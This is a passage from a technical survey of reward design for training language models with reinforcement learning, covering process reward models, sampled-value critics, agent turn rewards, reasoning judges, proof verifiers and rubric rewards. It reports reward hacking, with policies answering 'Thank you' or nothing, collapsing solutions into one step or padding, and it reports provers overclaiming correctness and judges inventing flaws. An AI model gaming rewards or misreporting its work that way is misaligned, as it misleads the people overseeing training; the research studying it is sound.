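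Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. PRMs already work this way in best-of-n selection, where a solution is often only as good as its worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one receive its score, and later steps receive zero. Suppose a PRM that scores steps between −1 and +1 reads this four-step attempt at the primes problem:

| Step | PRM score | Value with the sum | Value with the minimum |
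|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the eight primes | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 18 | −0.8 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 60 | +0.7 | +0.9 | 0 |
| 18 + 60 = 78 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, the sum gives every step a positive value, including the false addition. It also rewards padding. If the policy lists the primes twice more, at +0.9 each time, the value of the whole response rises from 1.0 to 2.8, while the minimum stays at −0.8.

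In practice, the method (called PURE) only rescales the step scores and leaves the rest of the training code alone:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the false addition gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the minimum kept training stable for over 200 steps. The best saved model averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks, and training reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% of the steps. But around step 270 the policy began to exploit the PRM in another way, answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step with no information about whether anything follows, so a harmless first line got a high score. Every run that relied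 on the PRM alone eventually failed in this way.

Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems prevented that failure and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all the gain over answer checks alone came from AMC23, a set of just 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and answer checks alone averaged 45.3%. The results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence for the mixture, because its gain, from 43.8% to 47.6%, was spread over four of the five benchmarks.

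Small details in how rewards are calculated can create exploits. When Cheng and colleagues computed the baseline per step instead of per token, it penalised responses with more steps, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step. In another run, with doubled process rewards, long and repetitive responses that happened to reach the right answer earned full credit. Training collapsed within five updates after these responses first appeared.

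Taking the minimum also has a drawback for long chains of thought. It penalizes a mistake even if the model later corrects it, and long reasoning depends on such corrections. If the policy in the example had gone back, changed 18 to 17 and reached 77, the worst step would still score −0.8.

### Written critiques and reference chains

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a PRM that writes out its judgement might recognise an empty answer or endless repetition. CAPO, a similar method in Zhang's survey, uses a language model, which can be the policy itself, to critique each step's correctness, relevance and contribution to the answer. It then converts the critiques into step rewards. This needs no separate scorer or sampled completions, but a model may overrate its own steps, and critiquing a 20,000-token response requires generating a lot of text. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes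 a related finding from Self-PRM, that reinforcement learning can give a model some ability to score steps without training it to do so.

Probabilistic process supervision (P2S), from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, avoids judging steps and compares them with a reference chain instead. The policy sees the question together with the correct answer and writes several chains of thought. P2S keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable. It then cuts each ordinary response into equal pieces, which gets around the problem of step boundaries, and scores a piece by how much the text so far helps the policy to continue the reference chain:

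step reward = ln P(rest of the reference | text so far) − ln P(rest of the reference | text so far, masked)

P2S tries every point at which the response could join the reference and takes the highest value. If a correct list of primes raises the probability of the remaining reference text from 10% to 40%, the reward is ln 4, or +1.39. If a wrong list lowers it to 5%, the reward is −0.69. Later pieces count for more, so an early false start reduces the total reward only slightly. P2S uses these scores only when every response in a group is wrong, a case in which GRPO with an answer check provides no training signal.

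Zhong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on questions with short free-text answers. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the smaller model scored 70.7%, compared with 67.6% for RLPR, which rewards only the probability of the answer. On medical questions it scored 24.3%, but the untrained model scored 22.9% when prompted to reason step by step. The method depended on a good reference chain. With a randomly chosen chain, the DROP score fell to 66.2%, below the 68.4% reached without any step reward.

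P2S needs roughly K + m² extra passes through the model for each response, where K is the number of candidate chains and m is the number of pieces. Ten pieces need about 100 passes and a hundred need about 10,000, so P2S caps m. The responses in these experiments averaged only about 150 tokens, so the experiments don't test long reasoning.

### From sampled values to a trusted critic

A step's advantage can also be the progress it makes. Setlur's group had measured progress with a separate prover, but here it is the change in the policy's own chance of success, called the value V of the partial response. These changes add up to the final reward minus the value at the start, so padding gains nothing. For example, repeating the list of primes earns zero because it doesn't change the chance of success.

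PPO predicts V with a separate network, called a critic or value model, which needs another 112 gigabytes of memory when training a 7-billion-parameter policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critics ranked alternative steps poorly, even though the critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, a standard sign of good training. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect it had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that follows.

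VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with sampling to estimate V. The current policy completes the solution nine times from each step, and the share of correct answers is the estimate. Monte Carlo step labels come from similar completions, but VinePPO uses the result directly instead of training a scorer on it. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of 17 percentage points when the true value is 50%. Even so, VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods on MATH and GSM8K with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one.

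This takes much more compute as responses get longer. Scoring a 20,000-token response with nine completions from each of 100 steps takes about 9 million tokens, or 450 times the response's length, if the completions average about half the length of the response.

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, September 2026) returned to a learned critic and relied on it much more heavily than other recent methods with critics, which run every response to its end and use the critic mainly as a baseline. Its method, AC2, often stops responses early. It cuts an old response at a random point, say after 20,000 tokens, and has the policy write 16 continuations of 10,000 tokens each. The critic estimates the chance of success at the end of each continuation, and the advantage is that estimate minus the group's average. The continuations take 160,000 tokens in total, while finishing all 16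 could take up to 480,000 under the experiment's limit of 50,000 per response.

The critic is the policy, prompted to answer with a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When a problem has been solved before, the prompt includes the earlier solution, which made the critic more accurate at every checkpoint tested. AC2 uses the critic's estimates on a problem only when the critic's recent errors are small, both overall and on that problem, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. Otherwise, it finishes the responses and uses their real rewards. Without the check on individual problems, one variant's score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% in ten steps, while the same variant with the check reached 15.3%.

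Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. AC2 peaked at 20.6% and GRPO at 18.5%. AC2 passed GRPO's peak with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, a measure that closely tracked total GPU time in the main run. Assigning credit more finely, with continuations of only 2,000 tokens, lowered AC2's peak to 16.6%, and the score then fell. A critic can apparently judge progress over 10,000 tokens more reliably than over 2,000.

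The critic-based advantages correlated only weakly (0.39) with those from finished responses, which are also noisy. A language model graded the proofs in both training and the final test, so part of the gain could reflect what that model tends to score highly. AC2 must encounter each problem more than once to estimate whether its critic is reliable on that problem, so it doesn't suit training on a stream of new problems. *TPPO* (October 2026) also tries to improve the value model without extra completions or step labels.

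### Turn-by-turn rewards for agents

*A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes agents among the applications of step scoring. However, the methods used for mathematics are hard to apply to agents. To sample nine completions from turn 12 of an agent's run, a system has to restore the files, the database and the web session to their state at that turn. Judging the turn directly is no easier, because whether a search query was good, for example, depends on what the search returns.

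A written record of the run may not show whether a step helped, either. Suppose an agent retries a request only when a server is busy, and every run succeeds. The log doesn't show whether the retry helped or the server would have recovered anyway. Zhang proves more generally that when part of the environment is hidden, two environments can produce identical records even though the same action helps in one and harms in the other.

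The simplest method is to give partial credit for subgoals. An agent that has to move a customer's flight could earn a quarter of the reward each for finding the booking, choosing a permitted flight, changing the ticket and charging the right card. These checks are exact and take little compute, but the weights can give a bad outcome a high score. An agent that completes the first three steps but charges a stranger's card would get 0.75, even though the result may be worse than doing nothing.

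Many turns have no such check. One design from 2025 uses automatic checks for turns that allow them, such as database queries, and a language model's judgement for the rest, such as planning. According to Zhang, the mixture did better than either kind of reward alone. Rubrics for coding agents take the use of a judge further, with written criteria. SWEET-RL, from Meta, trains a critic that sees the correct answer and the rest of the run while the agent sees neither. AgentPRM avoids rerunning the environment by learning each turn's value from the next one:

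V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ]

If the agent's position has a value of 0.4 before a turn and 0.6 after it, and the turn itself earns no reward, then a learning rate α of 0.1 with no discounting of later rewards (γ = 1) raises the first value to 0.42. Over many runs, these updates carry the effect of success at the end back to the values of earlier positions, and they spread errors in the same way.

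AgentPRM reportedly needed one-eighth as many samples as a PRM trained on sampled completions, but this comparison between two step scorers doesn't show whether either works better than checking only the final result. Two other results address that question more directly. Turn-PPO, which treats each turn as a single action, trained more stably than ordinary PPO and finished higher on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle. TARL, in which a language model judges every turn, raised the pass rate on τ-bench, a test of tool use in customer service, by more than 6% over strong reinforcement learning baselines. TARL also included mathematics problems in training, so the turn scores may not account for all of the improvement.

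### Better credit or more responses?

An alternative to all these methods is to spend the same computation on generating more responses and check only their outcomes. Extra responses need no second model, can be generated in parallel, and add no new score for the policy to exploit. DeepSeek dropped PRMs partly because of the computation they required, and Cui and colleagues acknowledged in early 2025 that the leading models relied mainly on outcome rewards.

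Few experiments use equal compute to compare scoring steps or tokens with scoring only outcomes. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave VinePPO and GRPO the same number of training responses, but they didn't count VinePPO's nine completions per step, and they compared its running time with PPO's, not GRPO's. PRIME kept a lead of about 4% when both sides used 16 responses per problem instead of four, so larger groups don't make token rewards redundant. But that experiment didn't compare PRIME with a larger outcome-only batch that used equal compute. AC2 comes closest to a fair test on long reasoning, but it used one small model and 60 problems. Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that scoring steps or tokens speeds up learning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The evidence that it raises final performance is weaker, and much of it comes from Qwen models on older mathematics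 benchmarks, where Shao's group showed that even random rewards can produce large gains.

Sampling more responses helps little when success is very rare, because even a large group will seldom contain a successful one. Most of the step-level methods don't help much either. VinePPO's completions would nearly all fail too, so almost every step would have a value of zero. PRIME discards such problems, and AC2 doesn't use its critic on a problem until the policy has solved it. P2S does provide a signal, because it builds its reference chain by showing the policy the answer, but it ranks failed attempts by how closely they lead into one particular solution.

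## 2025–2026: reward models that reason before they score

Most reward models up to 2024 read the prompt and response in a single pass, and a final layer turned the result into one number. They used no more computation on a subtle error than on a glaring one. A generative reward model instead writes a judgement, often after a long chain of thought, and a program extracts the reward from the text.

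*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which reasoning before scoring caught an error that an outcome reward model (ORM) missed. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He then pays $10 a month for Netflix, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. One solution treated $10 as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, so it priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. The ORM scored this solution 0.999, while a verifier that first checked each step in writing scored it 0.0015.

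### The probability of "Yes"

That verifier is a language model fine-tuned on right and wrong solutions. It reads the problem x and the solution y, writes a check v, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

r = P("Yes" | x, y, v)

The check can contain mistakes too, so the researchers sampled 32 checks of each solution and averaged the probabilities. If 30 checks find an error and give "Yes" a probability of 0.01, while two miss it and give 0.95, the average is 0.07. An ordinary ORM can't benefit from repetition because it returns the same number every time.

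The verifier learns from example checks. To produce them, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a reference solution with the correct answer while it wrote each check, then kept the checks that reached the right verdict. They supplied the reference because filtering by verdict alone works poorly when a random guess is right half the time. The verifier did not receive the reference solutions. Training it to write correct solutions as well made its verdicts more accurate.

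A 9-billion-parameter verifier trained on GSM8K raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate on that test from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among the model's solutions. On the harder MATH problems, which the verifier had not trained on, the rate rose from 28% to 44.6%. The verifier matched the ORM's best-of-32 result on MATH with only five solutions, but at 32 written checks per solution, it needed 160 checks, compared with the ORM's 32 quick scores.

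A version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as the ORM or slightly better, so most of the gain came from the written reasoning. Reasoning may matter less when the verifier can compare a response with a reference answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a generative verifier for that task without written rationales and uses its confidence as the reward.

### Three judges trained by reinforcement learning

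Zhang and colleagues' verifiers learned by imitating example checks. In April and May 2025, three groups published judges trained with reinforcement learning instead, much as DeepSeek had trained R1. The judge reads a question and some responses, reasons in writing and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches a known preference and −1 if it doesn't, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning that led to the right verdicts.

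*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles for each question, critiques every response against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. The choice of principles affects a judge's accuracy. On a set of difficult chat questions, an untrained Gemma model picked the better response 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with principles that had already led GPT-4o to correct verdicts.

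Training started with supervised learning on about 1.1 million general instructions and 186,000 filtered judgements. The researchers discarded judgements with the wrong verdict, and questions that the model judged correctly every time. For some questions they revealed the better response as a hint, but the model then sometimes took shortcuts to that answer in its critiques. The next stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. It needed a KL coefficient of 0.08, 80 times R1-Zero's, because the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question when the penalty was much weaker.

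In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge model to start by classifying each question as reasoning or chat. For reasoning questions, the judge solves the problem and then compares two responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria and applies it to the responses. The researchers first trained the judge to imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3, and then trained it with GRPO on fewer than 100,000 preference pairs.

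Microsoft trained its Reward Reasoning Models (RRMs), described in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), without example judgements to imitate. It started with open models that had already learned long reasoning from R1's outputs, then applied reinforcement learning using about 420,000 pairs of responses. GPT-4o had labelled 80,000 of the pairs, and another 180,000 each contained a correct and an incorrect response to a question with a known answer.

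An RRM compares only two responses at a time, so a larger group needs a tournament. A knockout among eight responses takes seven comparisons. A round robin takes 28, and the Elo system used in chess then converts the wins and losses into scores.

All three groups used RewardBench, a test in which the judge has to pick the better of two responses:

| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench, one judgement | RewardBench, with voting |
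|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 27 billion | 86.0% | 88.5% (32 votes) |
| RM-R1 | 32 billion | 91.4% | not reported |
| RRM | 32 billion | 91.2% | 91.9% (16 votes) |

A conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored about 94% on the same test without generating any text. But when choosing the best of 32 responses to MATH problems, it was right 56.3% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the larger RRM. A single benchmark can therefore be a poor measure of a judge's usefulness.

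Comparisons that hold the training data fixed are more informative. The Microsoft team trained a second judge, DirectJudge, on the same data and base models, but without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the RRM scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and DirectJudge scored 90.9%, but on the hard chat questions DirectJudge led with 85.1% to the RRM's 81.1%. Chen and colleagues trained two models on the same set of about 9,000 examples, one to write the reasoning and the other to give only the verdict. Over three benchmarks, the model trained to reason averaged 79.2% and the verdict-only model 76.6%.

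Reasoning did not help every judge on questions with checkable answers. On pairs where one response was verifiably correct, DeepSeek-GRM picked it 59.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a conventional Bradley-Terry model trained on compatible data. Liu and colleagues suggest that generative judges need stronger reasoning to check such responses.

### What extra judging buys

DeepSeek-GRM votes by adding up its scores from several judgements. Suppose it scores two responses 7 and 7, then 8 and 7, then 6 and 6. Two of the three judgements are ties, but the totals are 21 and 20. If these were the only two responses, GRPO would give that one-point gap as much weight as a larger one, even though it takes many votes before such a gap is likely to reflect a real difference in quality.

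The 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% over four benchmark scores with one sampled judgement, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Liu and colleagues also trained a second 27-billion-parameter model to predict which judgements were right. Counting only the half it rated highest raised the 32-sample average to 72.8%. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM matched a 671-billion-parameter judge by using plain voting over 32 samples. This comparison favours voting, however, because the larger judge had no reinforcement learning and gave only one judgement.

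Longer reasoning also helped. Chen and colleagues raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and testing, and its accuracy improved as the limit rose. Voting helps less as the judge gets better. Sixteen votes added 2.6 points to the 7-billion-parameter RRM's score on RewardBench, but only 0.7 to the 32-billion-parameter version's.

### Grading proofs

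A mathematical proof has no final answer to match, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to read them. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score s of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw. Experts scored a sample of proofs written for 17,503 competition problems. If the verifier predicts s′, its reward is

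R = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it follows the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it describes don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It judges whether the reported problems are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct score supported by invented flaws earns little or nothing.

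The third part is the prover, which writes a proof and then assesses it in the verifier's format. When asked to do both without this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (meta-verifier's rating of it)

If the meta-verifier gives its top rating throughout, the possible rewards are:

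| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover gives itself the same score | Prover claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The prover gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. But if the verifier misses a hidden flaw, the prover still gets a reward of 1.00, so the verifier has to improve along with the prover.

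New proofs from the prover supply the training data for this, and labelling them became automatic. The verifier writes many reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each reported problem is real. If it confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no problems, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. Writing many reports helps the verifier catch subtle flaws. For example, if one report has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent reports have a 99.9% chance. More reports don't help if the verifier can't recognise the flaw at all.

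For the hardest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs, wrote 64 reports on each, and then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs.

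The refinement rounds use the judgement as advice as well as a score. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a numerical score alone for each step is easy to hack and doesn't help an agent correct its reasoning. The paper's reward model therefore also writes a critique.

### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

A written judgement may not explain the verdict, because the model may have reached the verdict first and produced the reasons afterwards. In one example from *RM-R1*, the judge compared two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease and marked one down for including vision loss, which it called untypical. Chen and colleagues present this as a correctly identified inaccuracy, but the disease can damage the retina and impair sight, so the stated reason is doubtful even if the verdict was right.

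Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. Their judge writes several criteria, decides which response is better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. They compared its judgements with human feedback before and after reinforcement learning:

| Training | Right overall verdicts | Right verdicts on single criteria |
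|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarded for the overall verdict | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Then rewarded for the steps too (STEP-GRM) | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding the judge only for its overall verdict made it more accurate but made its stated reasons worse. The judge had the same incentive to invent flaws as DeepSeek's verifier, and STEP-GRM uses a similar remedy. A second model, called the probe, sees the two responses and one criterion but not the judge's overall verdict. The judge receives extra reward for each criterion on which it agrees with the probe.

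Suppose response A is more accurate, B is clearer, and they are equally polite. A judge that prefers A overall and rates it better on all three criteria gets the full reward for the verdict but only a third of the reward for the criteria. With STEP-GRM's weights, including 0.2 for format, its total reward is 1.53, compared with 2.20 if it had judged all three criteria correctly. The judge also learns from reference rubrics during training, which helps it choose relevant criteria.

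These results don't settle whether the reasoning causes the verdict. A direct test would be to change the written reasons and check whether the verdict changed. Another language model also did the matching against human feedback, so the percentages include its errors. The experiment shows that a judge can become more accurate while its explanations become less trustworthy, which matters to anyone who reads them to learn why a response scored well. On standard benchmarks, the fix made a smaller difference, raising the average of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 78.3% to 79.7%.

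### When reasoning is worth its cost

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative judges are much slower than conventional reward models of the same size, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. In one of Microsoft's training runs, each group of eight responses required 32 comparisons. If a comparison takes 2,000 tokens, judging the group takes 64,000, or 8,000 per response, which could easily exceed the length of the response itself. Liu and colleagues say that a judge can write eight or so samples in parallel with little extra delay, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

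Another answer is to reason only about difficult cases. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, built E-GRM, which first produces five quick answers. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of thought, and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, 58% of the problems needed no chain of thought. Compared with reasoning about everything, this cut computation by 33% and delay by 35%, and accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%. (The paper's text claims larger savings of 49% and 62%, which its own table of results does not support.)

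Xue and colleagues suggest that unnecessary reasoning gives a model extra chances to go wrong on easy questions. DirectJudge's lead on hard chat questions also suggests that more reasoning is not always better. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, E-GRM's three sizes scored within 0.3 points of the matching RM-R1 models, so selective reasoning seems to lose little. Its weakness is that agreement measures confidence rather than correctness, so a judge with a consistent bias will give the same answer all five times and skip the reasoning.

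### Biased judges and circular training

Judges can favour whichever response they read first, as Lee's group had found with AI annotators. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 70% of the time, a fixed order gives one response 70% of the wins, while shuffling the order each time gives each response half. Shuffling turns the bias into noise, which more votes reduce, so Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before every sample. Microsoft also instructs the judge in its prompt to ignore order and length, but this is a weaker safeguard because the judge may not comply.

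Shuffling the order of responses can't correct self-preference, a judge's tendency to score text higher when it resembles its own, because reordering doesn't change a response's style. GRPO cancels any bonus that all the responses in a group share, but the responses most like the judge's own writing can still score higher than the rest. This risk applies to Microsoft's experiments, where the judge and one of the policies were both trained on R1's outputs, and to DeepSeekMath-V2, whose prover started each round as a copy of the verifier.

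Training a judge on verdicts also seems circular. If a rule can supply the right verdict, it can usually serve as the reward without a judge. Otherwise, the verdicts come from people or other models, and the judge learns their mistakes. The usual reply is that judging skill transfers from questions with known answers to questions without them. Zhang and colleagues' verifier transferred from school arithmetic to competition problems, but both are mathematics with checkable answers.

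*DeepSeekMath-V2* argues instead that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so people can teach models the easier skill and let them do most of the searching. Some of the evidence is circular, because the meta-verifier that rated the verifier's reports had also helped train the verifier. Its rating of their quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The last two rounds of training used no human labels for new proofs. The paper says the automatic labels agreed well with experts but gives no figures. The competition results are more convincing because people graded the finished proofs.

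### From better judges to better policies

There is more evidence that these judges are accurate on benchmarks than that training with them produces better policies. *Generative Verifiers* and the DeepSeek-GRM paper both left reinforcement learning with their judges to future work. The Microsoft team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions without answers, using Elo scores from the larger RRM as the reward. The policy's accuracy rose steadily on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This shows that the reward works, but not that it is better than a conventional one.

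The same team also used DPO to train another policy on labels from three judges, and measured the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests that a language model grades:

| Source of the labels | Judge's RewardBench score | Policy's Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 51.9 |
| RRM, 7 billion parameters | 82.2% | 53.8 |
| RRM, 32 billion parameters | 91.2% | 55.4 |

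Most of the improvement occurred regardless of which of the three judges was used, and the confidence intervals of the trained policies overlap. The smaller RRM was less accurate than GPT-4o on RewardBench, yet the policy trained on its labels scored at least as well.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar DPO experiment with a model that started at an average of 40.3 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Labels from their 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM raised the average to 48.8, compared with 47.1 for labels from a conventional Skywork reward model. Labels from the 4-billion-parameter STEP-GRM raised it to 46.9, slightly below the conventional model's result. Labels from a language model that was only prompted to judge lowered it to 37.7.

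Both DPO experiments compared judges that differed in training data, size or base model as well as in whether they reasoned. The Microsoft team's policy experiments used only RRMs and GPT-4o. DirectJudge would have been a suitable control, because it shared the RRMs' data and base models and differed mainly in giving its verdict without reasoning first.

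## 2025–2026: written criteria as rewards for open-ended tasks

A rubric breaks the judgement of an open-ended response, such as an explanation of opportunity cost, into several smaller ones. A person or a model writes criteria for the particular prompt and gives each a weight. A judge model reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not, and a program combines the marks:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

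where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rubric for opportunity cost has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Defines it as the value of the best alternative given up | 5 | Yes |
| Gives an example with numbers | 3 | No |
| Explains any technical terms | 2 | Yes |

The reward is (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A rubric whose only criterion is that the answer equals 77 would be an ordinary answer check, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RLVR as a special case of its method.

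### The first results

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why a doctor corrects only part of the deficit at first. Four other criteria, worth fewer points, include showing the calculation.

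The researchers tried the weighted sum and also a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The looser method worked slightly better overall. Compared with the same kind of rating without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on science questions from GPQA. (Both are relative gains.) A smaller experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, shows where the gain comes from:

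| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer without a rubric accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows. The paper calls even its weakest rubric significantly better than this baseline, but the difference is 0.3 points. In the main results, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench responses, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts.

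In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used criteria to label preference pairs for DPO. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write checklists for 130,000 real user requests. The model then scored two responses to each request from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, averaging 25 samples for each score. A short program also checked suitable items, such as a required keyword. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

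| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows explicit constraints, and the last two cover general requests. Only the checklist improved all five scores, but the Skywork reward model did better on both general tests, so the paper's title is too strong. The cleanest evidence for checklists comes from comparing the same judge with and without one. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages.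 With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

Researchers have since applied rubrics to longer tasks. DR Tulu trains a model for research that involves searching many sources. It bases its criteria on search results and revises them as new habits appear in the model's responses, according to *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). For software agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) starts with criteria and weights from a teacher model, which can overweight secondary behaviour. It then searches for weights that rank an agent's past runs in the order of their actual outcomes, even when noise changes the judge's scores. For example, the search could lower a high weight on tidy comments if runs with them succeeded no more often than others. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that using answer checks for closed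 questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Who should write the criteria

In Gunjal's experiment, rubrics written by doctors did about as well as rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers. Without the reference answers, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of only 32.4%, and rubrics from GPT-4o, the best model tested, led to 34.2%. Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter, but it can come from an expert's answer instead of a list of criteria. This is cheaper, though any mistake in the answer can become an essential criterion. For example, if 150 milliequivalents were the wrong dose, the policy would lose points for recommending the right one.

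Models were less successful at writing criteria about mistakes to avoid. Removing these criteria from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing them requires anticipating how a model will fail, which often takes human intuition and expertise. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

A model can also identify likely failures by reading sample responses. Viswanathan and colleagues showed the checklist writer responses of varying quality and had it list the ways they could fail. These checklists led to a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 72.8 for checklists written from the request alone, but made no real difference on InFoBench. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object that criteria drawn from sample responses can miss a requirement that every sample meets or every sample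 violates. Their rubric writer sees only the request. Their system did well, but it also uses a different kind of judge, so its results don't show which source of criteria is better.

Another option is to revise the criteria during training. OnlineRubrics, a method from 2025, compares the current policy's responses with those of a control model at every step and adds criteria based on the differences. Ryu and colleagues tested it on medical questions by having GPT-5.4 compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's without seeing the rubric. The policy trained with OnlineRubrics won 10.6% of the comparisons, and the one trained with fixed rubrics won 3.1%. Revising the criteria helped, but GPT-5.4 still judged the answers much worse after either kind of training than before it.

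### What a weighted sum hides

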